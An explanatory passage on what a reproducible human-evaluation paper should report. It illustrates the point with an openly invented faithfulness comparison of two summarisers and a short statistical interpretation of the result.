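Even without a shared task, a paper can include enough detail for someone else to repeat its study. The table shows the minimum such a paper would report, using an invented comparison of two summarisers, A and B.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems | Exact model versions, dates of use, full prompts and settings |
| Sources | 100 reports of council meetings, drawn at random from 2,140 published in early 2026 |
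| Criterion | Faithfulness (in QCET, Absence of Additions and Consistency with Input) |
| What counts as the source | The report's text, headline and date |
| Instruction to annotators | "Mark anything the report does not support, even if you know it is true", with five examples |
| Rule for each summary | Unfaithful if at least two of three annotators mark something in it |
| Annotators | Three professional proofreaders who did not know the authors |
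| Pay and time | $25 an hour; about eight minutes per summary |
| Training and checks | 20 practice summaries; ten planted errors, of which the annotators caught 8, 9 and 10 |
| Interface | Screenshot; searchable report beside the summary, system names hidden, random order |
| Who judged what | Each annotator judged all 200 summaries |
| Agreement | All three agreed on 168 of 200 summaries; Fleiss' kappa 0.62 |
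| Result | A unfaithful on 12 reports, B on 20, including five on which both were |
| Average length | A 61 words, B 118 words |
| Files | Reports, summaries, analysis code and every annotator's marks |

A failed less often than B, 12 times against 20, but the difference could be due to chance. On the 22 reports where only one system failed, A failed seven times and B 15 times. If the systems were equally faithful, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 13% of the time. B's summaries are also nearly twice as long, which gives them more chances to contain errors. A repeat of the study would allow a better comparison if it used more than 100 reports and asked both systems for summaries of the same length.
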